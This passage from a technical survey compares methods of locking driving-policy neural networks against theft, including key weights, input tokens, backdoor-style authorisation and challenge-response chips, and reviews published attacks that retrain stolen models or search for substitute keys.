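| AdvParams | 93.07% / 87.19% | 94.27% / 91.80% | 87.35% / 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 93.07% / 90.29% | 94.27% / 93.40% | 87.35% / 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 93.07% / 81.71% | 94.27% / 80.07% | 87.35% / 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 92.60% / 10.01% | 91.26% / 10.00% | 88.88% / 1.02% |

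After the update, using the key to the first lock improved performance on the hardest task by a third of a percentage point. This is a severe test, because switching from digits to photographs changes a network much more than a month of new driving data would. A small update might weaken the lock less, but a manufacturer could not rely on that and would have to retest the lock after every release.

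A car maker can also avoid the problem with an older lock. The maker keeps the unlocked original on its own computers, updates it, locks the result with a new key and sends every car the whole file. For a 200-megabyte policy and 100,000 cars, this means 20 terabytes of downloads per update. Whoever does the updating also needs the original, so this method doesn't work for, say, a lorry operator that wants to adapt a locked policy to its own routes without holding the unlocked weights.

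### Updating only the key weights

AdaLoc uses the same weights for the key and for updates. It scores each neuron by adding up the absolute values of its weights, so a neuron with weights 2 and −1 scores 3 and one with 0.3 and −0.2 scores 0.5. The weights of the highest-scoring 5 per cent of neurons in each layer become the key. To lock the network, the developer stores the values of the key weights elsewhere and sets those weights to zero. To unlock it, an authorised computer writes the stored values back. Neither step needs training data or retraining.

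For an update, the developer restores the key and trains only those weights:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_r; \theta),\, y_r\big) \quad \text{with } \theta_j = \theta_j^{*} \text{ for all } j \notin S$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_r$ and $y_r$ are the new examples and their correct answers, $\theta^{*}$ is the old set of weights and $S$ is the set of key positions. The condition on the right freezes everything outside the key, so the update does not change the part of the network that a thief can read and reveals nothing new. If the key holds 5 per cent of a 200-megabyte policy, each car downloads only 10 megabytes, or 1 terabyte across the fleet.

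Wang and colleagues support the design with five theorems. The first is that if locking removes a share $\alpha$ of the weights in each of $L$ layers, starting with the largest, the variance of the network's output shrinks to at most $(1-\alpha)^L$ of the original bound, pushing the network towards giving the same answer to everything. Removing 5 per cent of the weights in each of ten layers gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. That reduction would not be enough to ruin a classifier, which picks its largest output and would make the same choice if all its outputs shrank together. The theorem also assumes fully connected layers with weights that behave like independent random numbers averaging zero, which training does not guarantee. The evidence that the lock works is therefore mostly experimental.

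The next two theorems ask when training only the key is as good as training everything. The main condition is

$$\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \hat{\theta} \rVert \le \frac{\epsilon}{B_\sigma^{L-1} B_\theta^{L-1} B_x}$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the set of weights that full fine-tuning would have produced and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference in output. $B_\sigma$ limits how steeply a neuron's output can rise with its sum, $B_\theta$ limits how much a layer can magnify its input, and $B_x$ limits the size of the input itself. The proof also needs extreme weights to be rare.

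The permitted distance can shrink sharply as a network gets deeper. If every layer of a ten-layer network could double its input, the distance would shrink by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. Wang and colleagues argue that real networks usually magnify their inputs much less, and they checked the condition on two older image classifiers. In one case the distance was 0.51, against a limit of 0.96, and across all the tasks it was between 50 and 90 per cent of the limit. The theorem does not guarantee that a new network will meet the condition, so a developer would have to measure this for a driving policy.

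The last two theorems explain why freezing the small weights does little harm. In networks with rectifiers, the training signal that passes through a neuron is at most proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Neurons with small weights should therefore change little even when engineers train the whole network.

The results on images support this. Training only the key beat full fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of network and image collection, and was less than one percentage point behind in the other two. Picking the key at random was far worse. On pictures of flowers, one network reached 89.41 per cent with the key AdaLoc chose and 8.33 per cent with a random key of the same size.

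Training only the key worked less well on text, where it fell short of full fine-tuning in six of nine cases. On a collection of social media posts, one model reached 66.20 per cent, compared with 74.50 for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe the language results as on par, which is generous for that case. Their ten-class photograph test in the table also shows a loss of three points for authorised users. A driving developer would want to know in which situations such a loss occurred, because three points lost in easy motorway driving would matter less than the same loss among pedestrians at night.

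The experiments also did not test a network over a long series of small updates, which a driving policy would need. After several years, 95 per cent of the policy would still date from the first release. If new training data eventually required changes to the frozen part, the manufacturer would have to replace the whole file and choose a new key. Wang and colleagues tested only models that classify images or text, and say that models which generate content may have less stable keys. Many driving policies generate a path, so their keys may also be less stable.

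### Where the key is kept, and what happens when it leaks

AdaLoc's key is much larger than a conventional one. Five per cent of 100 million weights at two bytes each is 10 megabytes, which is about as much secure memory as a typical trusted execution environment has, according to Wang and colleagues. The list of key positions can stay in ordinary memory, because the zeros in the locked file already reveal them.

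The rest of the policy would not fit in the protected area. The drive computer could run the key weights there and everything else outside, but each layer needs both, so a policy with 50 layers that runs 20 times a second would have to combine the two parts 1,000 times a second. Wang and colleagues report no timings. Alternatively, the computer could write the key weights into ordinary memory when the car starts, but they would then be unprotected while the car is on.

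The table compares the four main designs. The entries on replacing a leaked key are inferences from how each lock works.

| Design | Retraining needed | Added time when running | Where the key is kept | Replacing a leaked key | Accuracy with and without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues: encrypt every weight | None | Small for two small networks, larger for a third | Master key in a security chip | Encrypt the whole policy again and send it to the cars | Unchanged with; guessing without |
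| Xue and colleagues: spoil a few dozen weights | None | Not measured; a few dozen subtractions at start-up | A short list, which needs protected storage | Spoil different weights in the next version and send the whole file | 91.01 to 94.85% with; 6.94 to 10.86% without |
| Chakraborty and colleagues: flip signs in the chip | Yes, with the key in place | One possible sign change per protected neuron, in hardware | Inside the processor | Put a new key in every affected chip and supply matching weights | Around 90% with, according to Xue and colleagues; 73.22 to 80.17% lower without |
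| Wang and colleagues: remove and update the key weights | None to lock; updates train only the key | Not measured | Trusted execution environment | Send new key weights with the next update | 88.88 to 98.29% with; 1.02 to 10.01% without |

As with an encrypted file, changing the key does not protect a version that someone has already unlocked. Anyone with an old AdaLoc key can also combine it with the unchanged part of any later release to recover the old policy. The sign-flipping design is the hardest to repair, because replacing a permanent key means replacing the chip, as on the Tegra X2.

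Like encryption, these locks do little against a car thief, or an owner who wants a forbidden function, because the car has the key. To keep them out, a lock has to depend on something the user presents, such as a signal added to the policy's input.

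## Making the policy respond only to a token

A developer can train a network to work only when its input images have been altered in a secret way, such as by rearranging the pixels or adding a faint pattern. The car can use the stored weights without decrypting or repairing them. Because the secret is applied to each image, a driver could bring it to the car and take it away afterwards, leaving a thief with a policy that does not work.

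Researchers tested these locks on still pictures and, in one case, text, but not in a moving car.

### Scrambling the picture

An early lock of this kind, from AprilPyone and Kiya's *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), divides each picture into square blocks and shuffles the values inside them. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a block two pixels wide and two high holds 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 values. The key sets a new order for those values, and the owner applies it to every block, both in training and in use. The blocks stay in place, which leaves enough structure for the network to learn from.

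The number of possible keys is the number of ways to order the values in one block. For a block $M$ pixels wide, that is

$$N = (3M^2)!$$

Larger blocks therefore give far more keys, but they also destroy more detail. AprilPyone and Kiya measured the resulting loss of accuracy on small photographs in ten classes. Guessing is right 10 per cent of the time on this task, and an unprotected network was right 95.45 per cent of the time.

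| Block | Values in a block | Possible keys | Accuracy with the right key | With a wrong key | With unshuffled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | About 479 million | 94.70% | 25.84% | 34.39% |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | About 1.2 × 10⁶¹ | 92.26% | 20.01% | 27.11% |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | About 3.6 × 10³⁵⁶ | 86.98% | 14.98% | 15.70% |

A computer that tried 1,000 keys a second would get through all the keys for the smallest block in five and a half days. It could never try them all for the 4 × 4 block, which lowers accuracy by about three points. The 8 × 8 block lowers accuracy by more than eight points, and its extra keys add no protection against that kind of search. The number of keys overstates the protection if an almost correct order gives almost correct answers, a problem that AprilPyone and Kiya left for later work.

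*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) adds two other ways to scramble a block, both of which change the values at secret positions. One inverts the brightness, so that 200 becomes 255 − 200 = 55, and the other encrypts the values. In both cases the key only marks each position as changed or unchanged, so a 2 × 2 block has just 2¹² = 4,096 keys. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) moves the shuffling inside the network, to the intermediate results passed between its layers.

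Shuffling could reduce accuracy more in driving than it does with small photographs, because distant obstacles occupy few pixels. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away appears 1,000 × 1.7 / 100 = 17 pixels high. Two 8-pixel blocks would cover nearly all of that person, and the shuffle would scramble the outline within each block.

### Training a network to need a token

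Later locks leave the picture mostly intact and add a token to it. They adapt an attack called a backdoor, in which someone trains a network to give a hidden response when the input contains a chosen pattern. In these locks, the token is the pattern and correct operation is the hidden response.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Backdoor*, use the simplest version. They train the network on pictures that carry the token and have the right label, together with pictures that have no token and a random wrong label. Training minimises

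$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{token}} \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{no token}} \ell\big(f(x), y_{\text{wrong}}\big)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, $\ell$ is the error on one of them, $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $y$ is the right label and $\lambda$ sets how much the pictures without a token count. On German traffic signs, an unprotected network reached 99.06 per cent. The locked one reached 98.55 per cent with the token and 9.40 without it. Authorised users lost more on a harder task, photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 76.35 to 69.90 per cent even with the token.

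Yang and colleagues used a fixed 3×3-pixel pattern as the token in their experiments, but they propose deriving it from a PUF, the kind of chip fingerprint that Dorfmeister and colleagues used to tie a network to one machine.

A fixed pattern has an obvious weakness. Ren, Li and colleagues, in *ActiveDaemon*, a method presented in 2024, point out that an attacker who obtains several authorised pictures can find the same token in all of them and extract it. Their own tokens differ for every picture and every user. Each user has an identity string of 127 bits, of which 64 carry the message and 63 help to correct errors. A separate network $G$ turns the string $s$ and the picture $x$ into faint noise, which it blends into the picture:

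$$x' = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\,G(x, s)$$

A small $\beta$ keeps the noise hard to see. About a fifth of the training pictures carried tokens and correct labels, and the rest had altered labels. On traffic signs, accuracy was 98.67 per cent without the lock, 96.04 with a valid token and 2.89 with none. Authorised users therefore lost 2.63 points on traffic signs, the task closest to driving, although Ren and colleagues claim a loss of less than 1.4.

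They also report that one trained model can serve up to 368 users, so a fleet of 100,000 cars with a token each would need 272 versions of the policy. In *IDEA*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024) make a separate version for every customer. They train one network to answer correctly when the customer's key is hidden in the input picture, and two others to answer randomly when the key is missing or wrong. They then train a single network to reproduce all three behaviours. A token from one car would not work with another car's policy, and a leaked copy could be traced to its source. But the manufacturer would have to train and test a policy for each car.

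Cai, Xiang and colleagues, in *AUTHNET*, start with a finished network and make use of neurons that do little. They choose a layer partway through and pick its least active neurons, for example 10 out of 256. The key consists of a mask $m$ and an offset $o$, which change each pixel of the picture:

$$x' = m \times x + o$$

The key multiplies a pixel's value by a mask and adds an offset, so a pixel of 0.6 with a mask of 0.4 and an offset of 0.1 becomes 0.34. Cai and colleagues adjust the mask and offset until keyed pictures strongly activate the chosen neurons while the other neurons respond much as before. They then retrain only the later layers to give the right answer when the chosen neurons are active and a random answer otherwise. Across six networks, the key increased running time by between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent.

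The lock also makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its input. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Cai and colleagues calculated how far every pixel could change without altering the answer. The limit was 0.00492 for keyed pictures, compared with 0.02554 in an ordinary network. They describe this difference as nearly tenfold, but it is about fivefold. They consider the sensitivity an advantage because an approximate key will not work. In a car it could be a hazard, since rain and camera noise also change pixels.

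### Putting the key inside the network

Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, leaves the picture alone and feeds the key into the network's middle layers as a list of numbers. The key changes each time the network runs:

$$k = \alpha^{\top} B, \qquad h' = h \odot \big(1 + \gamma \tanh(k)\big)$$

A set of random coefficients $\alpha$ combines the rows of a secret table of numbers $B$ into a key $k$. The policy then multiplies each of the layer's values $h$ by a factor that depends on the key. The function tanh keeps these factors within bounds, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect.

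Suppose the table has two rows, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Coefficients of 2 and −1 give the key (2, −1, 1). In every valid key the third number is the sum of the first two, and three random numbers almost never fit that rule. A real table might have 16 rows of several thousand numbers each, which makes a random key even easier to tell from a valid one.

Training with valid keys alone does not reliably lock a network. In one of Yan's tests, a network classified photographs with 90.4 per cent accuracy given a valid key, 90.1 per cent given a wrong one and 81.8 per cent given none. The later layers had become insensitive to the key, an effect Yan calls key absorption. The most effective remedy was to add a "reject" output and train the network to choose it when the key was wrong. Accuracy with a valid key was then 90.3 per cent, and the network rejected every picture paired with a wrong key.

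Yan also locked a small language model. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, was about 15 with a valid key and more than 38,000 with a wrong one. The result matters for driving because many driving policies generate a path, so a lock that only works on classifiers would be of little use.

An explicit rejection would suit a car better than a random answer, because ordinary software could recognise it and start a controlled stop. But if the developer puts the rejection on a separate output and leaves the class outputs alone, a thief could ignore the rejection and use the answers. When Yan tried this design, the network still classified 86.2 per cent of pictures correctly with a wrong key.

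The table compares the locks on the same task, small photographs in ten classes, and with the same type of network.

| Lock | Where the secret enters | Accuracy without the lock | Locked, with the token | Locked, without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprilPyone and Kiya, 4 × 4 blocks | Order of the pixels | 95.45% | 92.26% | 27.11% |
| Ren and colleagues | Faint noise, different for each picture | 93.41% | 92.36% | 11.30% |
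| Cai and colleagues | Mask and offset over the whole picture | 92.00% | 90.63% | 21.70% |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed pattern of 3 × 3 pixels | 94.23% | 94.13% | 6.02% |
| Yan, with a "reject" output | Numbers added partway through | 89.8%, with keys but no training to reject | 90.3% | 0%, all rejected |

The lowest figure in the last column does not always mean the best lock. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so a network that is right only 6 per cent of the time is still using information about the correct answer. Ren and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this. The figures also do not measure how well a lock resists someone who has the weights and tries to remove it.

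### Locking a policy to a place

A manufacturer may have permission to sell automated driving in one country and want the policy to fail in another. *Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) separates where a model may work from who may use it. Its method, CUPI-Domain, defines "where" by image style, including texture, brightness and background.

The method describes style by the average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the values $f$ inside the network. Removing both leaves the content:

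$$f_{\text{content}} = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The developer combines the content of unauthorised images with the style of authorised ones to produce examples between the two groups. The developer then trains the network to fail on these examples and on the unauthorised images, while staying accurate on the authorised ones. Training on the in-between examples confines the network's accuracy more closely to the authorised style.

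One network trained on handwritten digits kept its 99.2 per cent accuracy on those digits, but its accuracy fell from 98.0 to 6.5 per cent on a different collection of handwritten digits and from 38.2 to 6.0 per cent on photographed house numbers. The method also worked when the developer had no unauthorised pictures and had to synthesise them. Accuracy for authorised use then fell by an average of 0.41 points across four digit collections, compared with 0.02 points when the developer had real unauthorised pictures.

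Image style is an unreliable guide to a vehicle's location, because streets on either side of a border can look identical and the same street looks quite different after snow. Driving policies also need to cope with scenes unlike those in their training data, whereas CUPI-Domain trains a network to perform poorly on such scenes. The CUPI-Domain paper acknowledges that the method loses some generality when the unauthorised domain is unknown.

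An entitlement that lists permitted areas, checked against the car's satellite position, would follow a border far more precisely and be easier to change when a regulator approved a new city. Visual style might be more useful for tying a policy to a particular kind of camera, so that the policy worked badly in a rival's car. The manufacturer would then have to ensure that a replacement camera from another supplier did not lock out the owner.

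### Choosing a token for a car

The simplest token for a car is a physical pattern in front of the camera, perhaps on a removable frame. A camera focused on the road would blur anything a few centimetres from its lens, probably enough to erase a pattern as small as the one Yang and colleagues tested. A larger pattern would hide part of the view. Anyone could photograph the pattern, and every image the camera recorded would contain a copy of it.

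Dirt could obscure the pattern as well as the view of the road. The closest evidence is a digital test in which Ren and colleagues kept only a random subset of a token's pixels. With 60 per cent or less of the token in place, accuracy on the ten-class photographs fell sharply, to about 24 per cent. Mud covers connected patches instead of scattered pixels, so the threshold on a real lens could be different. Sunlight and headlights would also change the pattern's colours, and at night the camera might not capture it.

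The token could instead be a device between the camera and the drive computer that shuffles the pixels or adds noise. Dirt and glare would still affect the picture, but the device would apply its transformation exactly. A 1,920 × 1,080 camera running at 20 frames a second produces about 124 megabytes of uncompressed data a second. A pocket-sized key could hardly process several such streams by radio, so the device would have to be wired into the car. A thief would then get the device with the car, unless it worked only in combination with something the driver carries.

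A third option is to send the network a digital value alongside the image and the navigation command. The miniature vehicle's policy would then become

$$a = \pi_\theta(I, c, k)$$

where $k$ is the value from the token. The driver could carry the source of that value in a small key or a phone. It would not alter the picture, so it should interfere least with driving, though training the network to depend on it could still cost some accuracy.

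The table sets out how the three options would probably fare. Apart from the test with partial tokens, the entries are inferences.

| Token | Copying | Replay | Dirt | Lighting | Loss or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in front of the camera | A photograph may be enough | The same pattern works every time | Can spoil the token and the view | Changes the pattern's appearance | It can fall off or break, and each camera needs one |
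| Device that transforms the sensor stream | Harder if its key stays inside; comparing its input and output may reveal a fixed shuffle | Old video is useless for driving, but a copied transformation keeps working | Spoils the view only | Affects the view only | A fault cuts off usable images |
| Digital value sent to the network | Easy for software that can read it in memory | Works unless something checks that the value is new | No effect on the token | No effect on the token | A flat battery or radio interference can interrupt it |

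A digital value is the most practical of these for driving, but copying and replay remain serious problems, and changing the value does not solve them by itself. Yan's keys are different each time the network runs, but a recorded key remains valid because the network does not track which keys it has already received. Anyone who learns the secret table can also make unlimited new keys. Yan does not claim cryptographic security.

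### Why a challenge is stronger than a pattern

A fixed pattern is its own secret, so every use exposes it. A cryptographic chip can prove that it holds a secret without revealing it. The car sends the chip a new random number $n$, called a challenge, and the chip uses its secret key $K$ to calculate a response:

$$r = F_K(n)$$

The car accepts the token's response only if it is correct for the challenge, the random number the car sent. If the challenge has 128 random bits, the car will almost certainly never send the same one twice, so a recorded response is useless later. The key stays inside the token's chip, so a thief has to break into the chip to copy the token.

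If the response is a digital signature, the car can check it with a public key, as in secure boot, and stores nothing that could be used to make another token. However, the check shows only that the car can communicate with the token. A thief may be able to relay messages between a parked car and a token inside the owner's house, so the car also needs a way to tell that the token is nearby.

The car would normally check the token's response in ordinary software or a security chip. A neural network would be hard to train for this because it learns by gradual improvement and tends to give similar answers to similar inputs. In a good cryptographic function, changing one bit of the challenge changes about half the bits of the response, so training has no partly correct answers to improve on. An approximate check would also be useless. A network would need a record of which challenge is current,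 and cancelling a lost token could mean retraining the network. A conventional program can do all this exactly, and engineers can test it separately from the policy.

The same difficulty applies to the PUF that Yang and colleagues propose. A PUF can give a different response to each challenge, but a network trained on one pattern recognises only that pattern. To use new challenges, the car would have to check the response outside the network and then supply the fixed pattern itself.

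If the outside check only tells the driving software to start, anyone with full control of the operating system can skip it. A safer design keeps the secret that the network needs, such as Yan's table, in a trusted execution environment, which releases a value only after the chip has answered correctly. Someone who copied the weights without the secret would then have little use for them unless they found a way to remove the lock. Cai and colleagues also say that their key has to be isolated from the attacker, and mention trusted execution environments as one way to do this.

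Such a design should stop a thief who takes the car without its token. It would do less against a salvage buyer, who has the protected hardware. To restrict an owner, the manufacturer would have to tie each forbidden function to a separate token and withhold that token. The design would not stop a remote intruder, who can send commands while the rightful driver's token is in the car.

The designer must also decide how often the car checks the driver's key. If it checks only at the start, a thief who takes a running car can keep driving. If the network needs a new value from the key for every image, a radio fault could spoil the next plan within 50 milliseconds, while the car is moving at full speed. The car could instead check the key at the start and every few minutes, and let the trusted execution environment supply the network's values in between.

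## Testing a lock against someone who holds the model

A thief who copies a locked driving policy without its key can try to repair it by training it further. Inventors report low accuracy when the key is missing or wrong, but that result applies only if the thief does not attempt a repair. To judge a lock, testers have to attempt the repair with stated resources, then compare the result with a policy trained using the same resources but without the stolen copy.

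### What a fair test measures

Data is usually the attacker's most important resource. For an image classifier, this means correctly labelled pictures, and for a driving policy, recordings of the road with the path a competent driver took. A rival company may have thousands of hours of such recordings, while a car thief probably has none.

Computing power matters less, because repairing a network usually takes far less training than building one. Testers should still state how much they used, since stopping the attacker's training early can make a lock look stronger than it is. Most published tests used between 10 and 100 passes through the attacker's data.

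Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the lock works and lacks only the key, because inventors publish their methods and employees change jobs. Xue and colleagues tested a lock that corrupts a few dozen weights. Ordinary retraining restored their three networks to between 43.80 and 61.66 per cent accuracy, while an attacker who knew how the lock chose its weights reached 56 to 64 per cent.

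The attacker may also have a working car with a valid key. That car provides the correct driving output for every road it drives along, and it may let the attacker compare camera images before and after the token changes them.

Suppose the attacker has $n$ examples to train on. The advantage of having stolen the file is

$$G(n) = P_{\text{stolen}}(n) - P_{\text{fresh}}(n)$$

where $P_{\text{stolen}}$ is the performance of the retrained stolen network and $P_{\text{fresh}}$ that of a new network trained on the same examples. If $G$ is zero or negative, the thief might as well throw the file away, and no lock can do better than that. A thief who regains 80 per cent accuracy has not necessarily beaten the lock, because on an easy task a new network might reach 80 per cent too.

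For a driving policy, $P$ should be measured in closed-loop driving, for example as the share of routes completed without a collision. Accuracy on single pictures is a poor substitute because it does not show how much the mistakes affect the driving. At 20 decisions a second, a policy that is right 98 per cent of the time makes a mistake every two and a half seconds on average, which may or may not matter. How well the policy must drive depends on the attacker. A car thief may need only a few kilometres of passable driving, whereas a rival needs a policy fit to sell.

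### What retraining recovered

AprilPyone and Kiya, who lock a classifier by shuffling pixels, gave their attacker up to 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 2 per cent. With 4 × 4 blocks and a wrong key, the stolen network's accuracy was 20.01 per cent before retraining. Retraining on 100 pictures lowered it to 13.33 per cent, but 500 pictures raised it to 30.54 per cent and 1,000 to 45.46 per cent. The right key gives 92.26 per cent, so AprilPyone and Kiya concluded that the lock had resisted the attack.

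They did not train a new network on the same 1,000 pictures, so the 45 per cent could have come from the pictures alone, without the stolen file. Their attacker also trained the network to accept a forged key, although a thief would presumably prefer a network that needs no key. MaungMaung and Kiya later claimed similar resistance for a family of such locks, which they also tried on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The attacker again had only a small part of the training data.

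Judged only by the accuracy an attacker can recover, the sign-flipping lock that Chakraborty and colleagues built into a chip looks much worse. According to Alam and colleagues, an attacker with 10 per cent of the training data could restore the locked network to 82.43 per cent accuracy on pictures of clothing and 78.53 per cent on photographs in ten classes. *Preventing AI Misuse* calls this repair very easy, but it also reports that Chakraborty and colleagues got better accuracy from a network with random starting weights than from the locked one. If both networks had the same data, $G$ was negative and the stolen weights were a handicap. In that case, Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that the lock resists retraining is fair, at least for small pictures.

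Alam and colleagues tested their own lock, Deep-Lock, with the same share of the data. Because it encrypts every weight, retraining never got beyond random guessing. A thief with this much data could still do much better by training a new network. Ten per cent of the handwritten digits in the Deep-Lock test is 6,000 pictures, and in a later experiment by Yan a new network trained on only 5,000 digits reached 96.9 per cent accuracy. Deep-Lock's result suggests that the encrypted weights are worthless as a starting point, which is what a developer wants, though *Preventing AI Misuse* warns that Alam and colleagues describe their method too briefly for others to check the claim.

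Locks that change only a few weights leave the thief with much more of the trained network intact. In Xue and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, an attacker retrained the locked network on a tenth of the test pictures and raised its accuracy from 6.94 to 61.66 per cent. This recovered more than 60 per cent of the accuracy that the lock had removed, although Xue and colleagues took the result as evidence of robustness because the key gives 94.85 per cent. Wang and colleagues later undid the same lock almost completely in their update experiments. SCCH (2024), the research centre behind Dorfmeister and colleagues' chip-bound lock, describes retraining as a major threat to partially encrypted networks.

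Yan included the comparison that the other tests lack. He locked a small digit classifier with a "reject" output, then gave the attacker its weights but not the secret table.

| Labelled digits | Stolen network, retrained | New network | Advantage of the stolen file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 64.8% | 33.1 points |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.3% | 26.4 points |
| 500 | 98.8% | 88.9% | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 points |
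| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2 points |

With the right key the network scores 99.0 per cent. Retraining on fifty pictures, about five of each digit, therefore removed the lock almost entirely. A new network trained on 5,000 pictures still did not match that result, so having the file reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. Before retraining, the lock had looked excellent because the stolen network rejected 99.2 per cent of pictures when run without a key.

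Yan accepts that the method cannot withstand a leak of the weights combined with a little labelled data. Recognising digits is an easy task, and recovering a driving policy might take many more examples. But the reason for the failure probably applies more widely. The network had been trained both to recognise digits and to withhold its answer, so an attacker had to undo only the withholding.

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that its lock should survive fine-tuning, assuming that fine-tuning only slightly changes the network in the directions the lock depends on. This assumption is reasonable for a customer adapting a model, but a thief can choose how heavily to retrain and could make larger changes.

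### Searching for a substitute key

An attacker can also keep the weights unchanged and search for an input that unlocks the model. Cai and colleagues tested this attack on their AuthNet lock, which needs a mask and an offset applied to every picture, using different shares of the original training data. On photographs in ten classes, a substitute key made with 10 per cent of the data gave 70.93 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.95 per cent for the real key. On a second network, a key made with 5 per cent of the data gave 71.13 per cent, compared with 90.63 per cent for the real key.

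Cai and colleagues argue that coming within 10 points of the original network's accuracy would take at least half the training data, at a prohibitive cost. Results from their largest network, which sorts photographs into 100 classes, weaken that argument. A substitute key made with 2 per cent of the data, about ten pictures per class, reached 66.54 per cent accuracy, 8 points below the real key. Using half the data added fewer than 4 points. A new network trained on only ten pictures per class would be very unlikely to do as well.

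They also considered an attacker who has 100 pictures, each with and without the key. The attacker's estimate of the key from these pairs restored 42.29 per cent accuracy on one network and 48.28 per cent on another. More pairs did not help much. Adding noise to the authorised pictures cut the two figures to 28.90 and 42.85 per cent. Testers should include this attacker for cars that use a device to transform the camera stream. At 20 frames a second, someone who could tap the cable on both sides of the device might collect 100 pairs in five seconds.

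In another experiment, Cai and colleagues retrained locked photograph classifiers on other collections. The original task mostly still failed without the key, with accuracy between 21.99 and 48.74 per cent. But the retrained networks were good at their new tasks, reaching 96.47 and 98.04 per cent on German traffic signs. The choice of measure matters because a rival that wants a head start on a policy for its own cars would care more about the new task than the old one. However, they did not train networks from scratch for comparison, so the high accuracy on traffic signs may come mostly from the new training data.

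The table lists the attacks. The attacker made a substitute key in the row for Cai and colleagues and retrained the network in all the others.

| Lock and task | Attacker's data | Accuracy regained | With the key | New network, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprilPyone and Kiya, photographs | 1,000 pictures | 45.46% | 92.26% | Not reported |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, photographs | 10% of training data | 78.53% | Around 90% | Better than retraining, according to *Preventing AI Misuse* |
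| Alam and colleagues, photographs | 10% of training data | No better than guessing | Same as the unlocked network | Not reported |
| Xue and colleagues, traffic signs | 10% of test data | 61.66% | 94.85% | Not reported |
| Cai and colleagues, photographs | 10% of training data | 70.93% | 86.95% | Not reported |
| Yan, digits | 50 pictures | 97.9% | 99.0% | 64.8% |

The rows do not rank the locks, because the tasks and the amounts of data differ.

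### What a certificate guarantees

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee, which the other locks lack. They needed it because a search for a substitute token had defeated their basic lock. The substitute restored accuracy to 94.26 per cent on photographs in ten classes, slightly more than the real token's 94.13, and to 97.62 per cent on traffic signs.

Their remedy is randomised smoothing. The developer trains the network on pictures with added random noise. In use, the computer makes many noisy copies of each picture, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Small changes to the picture then hardly affect the vote. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $p_A$ a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the votes, no change to the picture smaller than

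$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

At $\sigma = 0.9$, the strength used for the ten-class photographs, a winning answer with 90 per cent of the votes gives an $R$ of 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15. If a stolen network gives a wrong answer with that share of the votes to a picture without a token, a substitute token smaller than 1.15 cannot correct it.

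That guarantee is narrow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 27 values in a 3 × 3 colour patch by half the range is a change of size 2.6, so a substitute token as small as the original could lie outside the guarantee. Yang and colleagues report how well the hardened networks resisted their attack, but not the radii for individual pictures, so their evidence that the lock holds is experimental. After hardening, the substitute token gave 14.18 per cent accuracy on the photographs and 14.24 per cent on traffic signs, no better than using no token.

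The guarantee also covers only the vote, and a thief who has the file can run it without the noise or the voting. It doesn't cover a thief who changes the weights either. Yang and colleagues tested retraining separately, on a version of the lock trained to resist it, and found that accuracy without the token stayed below 1 per cent. But their attacker had only 100 pictures. In AprilPyone and Kiya's experiment, an attacker with 100 pictures also gained nothing, but with 1,000 pictures, accuracy more than doubled.

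The hardening lowered accuracy for authorised users from 94.13 to 78.48 per cent on the photographs and from 98.55 to 62.75 per cent on traffic signs. Voting also takes time. If each decision needed 100 noisy copies, a policy running 20 times a second would have to run 2,000 times a second. No manufacturer could accept either the lost accuracy or the extra computation in a car that carries people.

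### What a lock adds to encryption

The retraining tests assume that the attacker has the weights but not the key. The reader who commented on *Preventing AI Misuse* doubted this assumption, because both have to be on the device while the model runs. Even a pixel-shuffling lock needs the key there to scramble each new picture. The reader asked what any of these locks adds beyond encrypting the weights when they are not in use.

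The reply from *Preventing AI Misuse* conceded that Deep-Lock can be seen as exactly that kind of encryption, and Xue and colleagues' lock as a lighter version that encrypts only the weights that matter most. But it argued that pixel shuffling and sign flipping are different, because their weights are useless without the secret even after decryption. It also agreed that papers on locks tend to be vague about how to keep the key safe.

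He mainly defended the lock as an extra layer. Some cars may lack trusted hardware because of its cost, and cannot use a server because of the delay. On a server, a lock could limit the damage from a break-in. It might also stop a small criminal group even if a state or a large company could get past it, which would leave fewer organisations for regulators to watch. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* likewise presents locks as a complement to encryption and trusted execution environments.

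Cai and colleagues call their lock a last line of defence because it stays in the weights after encryption and access controls have failed. They acknowledge that it works only while the attacker cannot get the key.

Whether that condition holds varies a great deal between the five attackers.

| Attacker | What a lock adds to encryption |
|---|---|
| Insider at the developer | Nothing if the insider can open unlocked weights. An insider with only a locked copy must retrain it, but can probably take some training data too |
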